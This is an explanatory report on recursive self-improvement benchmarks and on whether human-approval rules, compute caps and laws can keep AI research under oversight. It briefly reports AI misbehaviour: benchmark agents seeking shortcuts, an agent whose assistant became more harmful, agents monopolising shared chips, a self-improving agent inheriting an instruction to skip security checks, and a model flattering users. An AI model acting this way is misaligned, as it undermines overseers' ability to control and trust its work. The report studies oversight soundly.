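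In December 2026, Yi and Gosai at Scale announced a broader test in *Introducing RSI Bench*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain makes the next one easier. The benchmark has 45 tasks, from choosing training data to making a finished model run more efficiently. An agent starts with a working baseline, has up to 12 chip-hours to improve it, and submits a method that the organisers score on a hidden test.

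An agent's score is how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect result it closes. On one task, the baseline solves 11% of problems, so an agent that solves 74% has closed 63 of the 89 points available, or 71%. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 13 models tested, averaged 29.7%. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. They describe agents that stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts.

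Yi and Gosai acknowledge that a perfect result may be impossible. Some tasks, for example, define it as zero loss, but no model can predict ordinary text without error. Yi and Gosai also give no human score for comparison. On the task with the 11% baseline, an expert who solved 35% of the problems would have closed only 27% of the gap to a perfect result. An agent that solved 37% would beat that expert and still leave about 70% of the gap open.

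### How all these results can be true

Most of the apparent conflict disappears once one looks at what each result compares AI with, and at what people had settled beforehand.

| Evidence | What people had settled | What AI was compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research detours | The problem under investigation | Human choices known to be poor | Preferred 64% of the time |
| Weak supervision | The problem and the scoring | Two researchers working for about a week | 97% of the gap, against 23% |
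| METR's assessment | The benchmarks | Anthropic's earlier progress | 1.9 times as fast |
| TasteVal | The problem | The best human attempt | 2.3 times as efficient |
| RSI Bench | The task, baseline and hidden test | A perfect result | 29.7% of the gap |

METR's result measures a company in which people and AI work together, while RSI Bench tests agents working without human help. AI can double such a company's pace without being able to run the whole process, so a low score on RSI Bench does not rule out a large contribution to the work of skilled researchers.

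The same model can score very differently depending on what its results are measured against. GPT-6 Astra closed about 25% of the gap on RSI Bench, but a median of 76% across 12 benchmarks in RSI Arena, the experiment in which ten agents each trained an assistant. The top of the RSI Arena scale was an assistant that NVIDIA had built from the same pretrained model, which is a much easier target than perfection.

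### Users' votes in automated development

RSI Arena is the most direct test of human feedback in this kind of work, because people contributed almost nothing else to the agents' second round of training. In the first round, each agent had six days, 1,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip) and $300 for its own model calls. For the second, Huang and colleagues gave each agent 213 to 276 comparisons involving its own model, each with the user's question, both answers and the vote. They did not tell the agents what patterns to look for.

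DeepSeek's agent produced the assistant that improved most, the one mentioned earlier for its much longer answers. With a correction for length and formatting, its first version would have won about 23% of votes against NVIDIA's assistant, and its second about 45%. Another agent's assistant also improved considerably, even though its answers stayed about the same length.

The votes did not protect against a serious fault. After the second round, the assistant trained by MiniMax's agent did better with voters, but its score on a test of harmful help rose from 2.6 to 24.5, where lower is safer. Most users presumably asked ordinary questions, so they would have had no reason to notice. The researchers had not mentioned safety in their instructions to the agents. After the first round, three assistants had already given more harmful help than the original pretrained model.

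People also had to step in while the agents worked. The agents shared a cluster of 64 chips, and some reserved so much memory that chips stood idle while other agents' jobs waited. No agent was responsible for the cluster as a whole, so the organisers set a limit on memory.

### Necessity or choice

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. In nearly all the papers, they found that people still audit the results and decide what to deploy, even when the signal for improvement is automatic. They give two separate reasons why people remain involved in setting research directions. Somebody must check whether an idea worked, and somebody must decide which ideas are worth checking. Better verifiers can make the first task easier but cannot help with the second.

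On the second task, people still seem to be better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, as judged by experienced researchers who had first discussed their disagreements. Claude Fable 5 agreed with these researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better. A model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose marks when it disagreed with them, because their preferences define the right answer.

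The same weakness appears outside AI research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. This fits with TasteVal, where the models did well after people had chosen the problem.

So people still choose research problems largely because the company needs them to if it wants the best results. Anthropic argues that this may not slow progress much, because most advances come from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and a few people can direct a great deal of that work. But in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents completed the engineering for two research papers and reviewers rejected both, which suggests that poor judgement can waste the work that follows. How much this matters depends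 on how often a project needs a new direction.

Human approval of code is closer to a choice. Anthropic could let Claude merge its own changes. It would probably move faster but miss more mistakes, and its staff would understand less of what their systems contain. One employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. Someone in that position can still approve changes but may not catch many mistakes.

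Anthropic already gives some of its AI research and development to Claude. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tracks how much of this work AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). People lead or share the rest, but the 26% figure alone does not measure how much of the rest Claude could take over.

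People choose to keep decisions about goals, computing budgets and releases because they want authority over the result. A model could recommend what to decide, and a company could adopt its recommendations automatically. Commitments to pause or wait before using a model also reflect people's wish to keep authority. Better models do not remove that authority, but competition can make it harder to exercise.

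The two kinds of decision also give power to different people. Managers control budgets and releases, while researchers have leverage as long as the company needs their judgement. The researchers who choose a leading company's problems would be much harder to replace than a group of raters if they refused to work. They would need to act soon, because the company can continue without them once a model can choose problems as well as they do, and the models' efficiency at designing experiments has lately been doubling every three months.

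## Rules that require human approval

A rule requiring a person to approve certain steps could still apply after Anthropic no longer needs researchers to choose its problems. But the rule would be a weaker control than the need, because a company can't proceed without something it needs but can break a rule, reinterpret it or lobby for its repeal.

### Promises by scientists and companies

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on "red lines" for AI. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out AI that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This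 also applies to AI that can create new systems at least as capable as itself.

Read literally, the line requires AI development to keep depending on human assistance as well as human approval. A company would cross it if managers signed off on every training run but AI agents did all the work. The signatories did not define "approval" or "assistance", or say who should approve. Another joint statement, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, would require developers of the most advanced models to satisfy regulators during training as well as before deployment.

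The Beijing statement is not binding, although senior Chinese officials welcomed it, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* describes the dialogues' later London declaration, which focuses on cyberattacks and biological misuse.

AI companies have set their own thresholds for AI-driven research. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if it makes a generation of progress take a fifth as long as in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI promised to strengthen security at High and to halt further development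 at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and a higher one for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Crossing the first threshold required Anthropic to improve its security and argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. By 2026 Anthropic was using an early-warning threshold, and METR found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed it.

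These thresholds trigger safeguards, and the company's own leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough. This is a form of human approval, but the leaders have a commercial interest in giving it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, doesn't change this because its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

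### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave specifics two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Although no incident had prompted it, Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

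The second commitment is an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

Neither commitment makes progress depend on anybody's approval. On the fifteenth day, Anthropic can start using the model unless somebody intervenes. The wait gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. Compliance with the wait is also easier to check than a judgement, because usage logs record what a model did and when.

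The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the 14-day training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate somewhat understates the effect. If Anthropic kept up the delay throughout a period of rapid AI self-improvement, the group estimates that it would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

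Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, does a simpler sum. If six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses control, six waits of 14 days would buy 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. Even that is generous, as he says, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits. In practice, the previous model can carry on with the research, so each wait costs only the difference in speed:

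delay = wait × (1 − research speed with the old model / research speed with the new one)

If the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one multiplies it by 2.5, a 14-day wait delays research by 14 × (1 − 2/2.5), or 2.8 days, and six waits delay it by about 17 days.

Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay the automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk. This power comes much closer to an approval rule, since somebody outside the company could refuse. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes his condition for going past certain capability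 thresholds, which is "corresponding improvements in safety and security".

### Laws and bills

The main AI laws in force do not appear to require a person to approve any step in training. The European Union AI Act's article on human oversight covers high-risk systems in use, such as software that screens job applicants, and its duties do not yet apply. Developers of large general-purpose models must notify the European Commission when training computation passes 10^25 operations, but they do not have to wait for permission.

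California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them for not following it. If a company wrote into its framework that a named person must approve each major training run, that promise would have some legal force. But the company could later remove it, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

Two proposals would go further. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes a federal bill that Representative Ro Khanna planned to introduce. The bill would ban recursively self-improving models until federal guardrails exist and an agency approves the activity. The agency would also license training, and employees who disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties. Stan's account relies on a summary that Khanna gave to CNBC, and the bill's definition of self-improvement, which would largely determine what the ban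 covers, is not yet public.

In California, Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December 2026. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the package as including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. According to Focal News' more detailed *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving companies could use for self-improvement, and make them wait before using new models to train others. A state office would adjust both limits every quarter. Despite the bill's name, neither limit requires human approval.

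### Chips compared with people

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that computing power suits regulation because it is detectable, excludable (users can be denied access) and quantifiable, and because the chip supply chain is highly concentrated. Human feedback meets these criteria much less well, and approval by a company's managers falls in between.

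| Property | Computing power | Human feedback | Managers' approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High: large data centres, heavy use of electricity | Low: people can rate answers on any laptop | Low: it happens inside the company |
| Excludable | High for new chips, lower for those already sold | Low: developers can use other raters, old data or AI | Medium: a regulator can forbid a run but must catch violations |
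| Quantifiable | High: chips and operations | Medium: hours and labels, but not their value | Medium: signatures, but not the thought behind them |
| Concentrated supply | High: a few firms design and make advanced chips | Low for people, medium for the firms that recruit them | High: a few managers at a few companies |

The main difference between the middle and last columns is that the last involves far fewer people. A regulator could not keep track of every specialist who writes rubrics, but it could identify the few dozen people who authorise the largest training runs.

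Controlling AI research through chips has weaknesses too. Much of the research that improves AI uses little computing power at a time. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 1.4 million chip-hours to train, while each research run in TasteVal could use at most 40 chip-hours. An inspector watching for large training runs would miss small experiments. A limit on the total computing power used for research would cover them, but the same chips can serve customers by day and run experiments at night, and the two uses look much the same from outside the building. Enforcing a cap on computing power used for self-improvement therefore requires the company's internal records and someone to decide which work counts.

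A cap set as a share of a company's chips also loosens as the company grows. A 10 per cent cap allows 10,000 chips at a company with 100,000, and 30,000 if the company triples its stock. California's quarterly reviews could correct for this. Fixed computation thresholds weaken in a similar way as training methods improve, because a later model can reach the same ability with less computation and stay below the threshold.

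Governments cannot recall chips already sold, buyers can smuggle them or rent them remotely, and China is building its own supply. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed controls could harm privacy and the economy, and could concentrate power.

Even so, Lifland prefers caps on the computing power used for AI research to rules that block a model until its developer shows that it is safe. The two could also be combined. Both the AI Act and SB 53 already use training computation to determine which developers they cover, and an approval rule could do the same. People would learn from the chips that a large run was planned, then decide whether it should go ahead.

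### Checking that approval was real

An approval rule must specify what people have to approve. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, and nobody could have usefully examined each one. A workable rule would require approval for only a few decisions, such as starting a large run, changing the training method or letting a new model work on its successor.

Chen and colleagues distinguish three arrangements: a person reviews each change, a person audits the results of an automatic process, or the system applies its own changes with no human review. Outsiders cannot easily tell which one a company uses because, as the survey acknowledges, they see only what the company publishes. A signature on file for a training run would not settle the question, since the run could have one under any of the three arrangements.

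The simplest test for someone with access to internal records is to calculate how much time reviewers have for each change. If 20 reviewers each work 40 hours a week and together approve 3,000 changes in that time, they have 16 minutes per change. If agents then propose ten times as many changes, the reviewers have about a minute and a half. A low figure is good evidence that approval has become a formality. A high figure does not prove that review is effective, since the contractors in OpenAI's CriticGPT experiment took far longer than 16 minutes and still missed many bugs.

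A low rejection rate is hard to interpret, because the reviewers may be careless or the proposals may be good. An inspector could test reviewers by planting changes with known faults and counting how many they approve. The test needs many planted faults, because a reviewer who catches all of 30 could still be missing nearly 10% of such faults, at the usual 95% confidence level. It also covers only the kinds of mistakes that somebody has already thought of.

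Reviewers may also miss faults introduced in earlier versions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with an AI agent that could rewrite both another agent and its own method of improving it. Some rigged test tasks led it to add a standing instruction to skip a basic security check on websites. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further development on clean tests. A reviewer who approved only the latest version, based on its recent scores, could easily have missed a fault that entered several versions earlier.

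All these checks require somebody independent inside the company. Amodei's proposed law would give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Khanna's auditors would report directly to the new agency. Anthropic could redact much of the evidence in METR's published report, but an auditor who reports to a regulator could at least show the regulator everything.

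### The case for and against mandatory approval

Competition is the most common objection. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an October meeting where some participants saw the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma and others disagreed.

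The disagreement has practical consequences, which an example with invented payoffs can illustrate. Suppose two companies each get 3 if both keep human approval and 1 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that company gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company then does better by dropping approval, whatever its rival does, so only enforcement can keep the rule in place. Now suppose that dropping approval alone is dangerous enough that the company doing so gets 2 instead of 4. Each company then prefers to keep approval as long as its rival does. Reliable evidence that the rival is keeping approval could be enough to maintain the rule, which makes verification more valuable than punishment.

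China complicates both versions. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary.

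Human approval adds little to training time at present, but it would add proportionally more as training runs got shorter. A three-day review adds about 5% to a 56-day run. If AI cut the run to ten days, the same review would add 30%, and the pressure to shorten the review would rise just as the models became more capable. Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors do not seem to have been alarmed. But one day's trading is weak evidence of what a permanent rule would cost a company, especially one whose rivals were not bound by it.

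Conitzer worries that people will approve what they do not understand because an AI tells them it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail after software has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges defer to a simple program on a familiar question, people will find it much harder to resist a superhuman model's argument about its even more capable successor. Approval without understanding could be worse than none if it gave a company a defence in court. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and Mowshowitz strongly agrees.

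Conitzer also gives a reason to keep people involved. Leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated them. A fully automated process can check only for failures its designers thought of, but a person with the authority to stop it can react to new ones, as OpenAI's staff did when GPT-4o began flattering its users.

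How well such a rule works depends on what happens when the reviewer is unsure. Under Anthropic's 14-day wait, the research goes ahead unless somebody objects in time. Under a true approval rule, it stops until somebody agrees, so an unsure or overworked reviewer delays the research instead of letting it through. The Beijing signatories also wanted the burden of proof to fall on developers, who would have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines. Under that standard, a reviewer who could not follow the model's argument would have sufficient reason to refuse.
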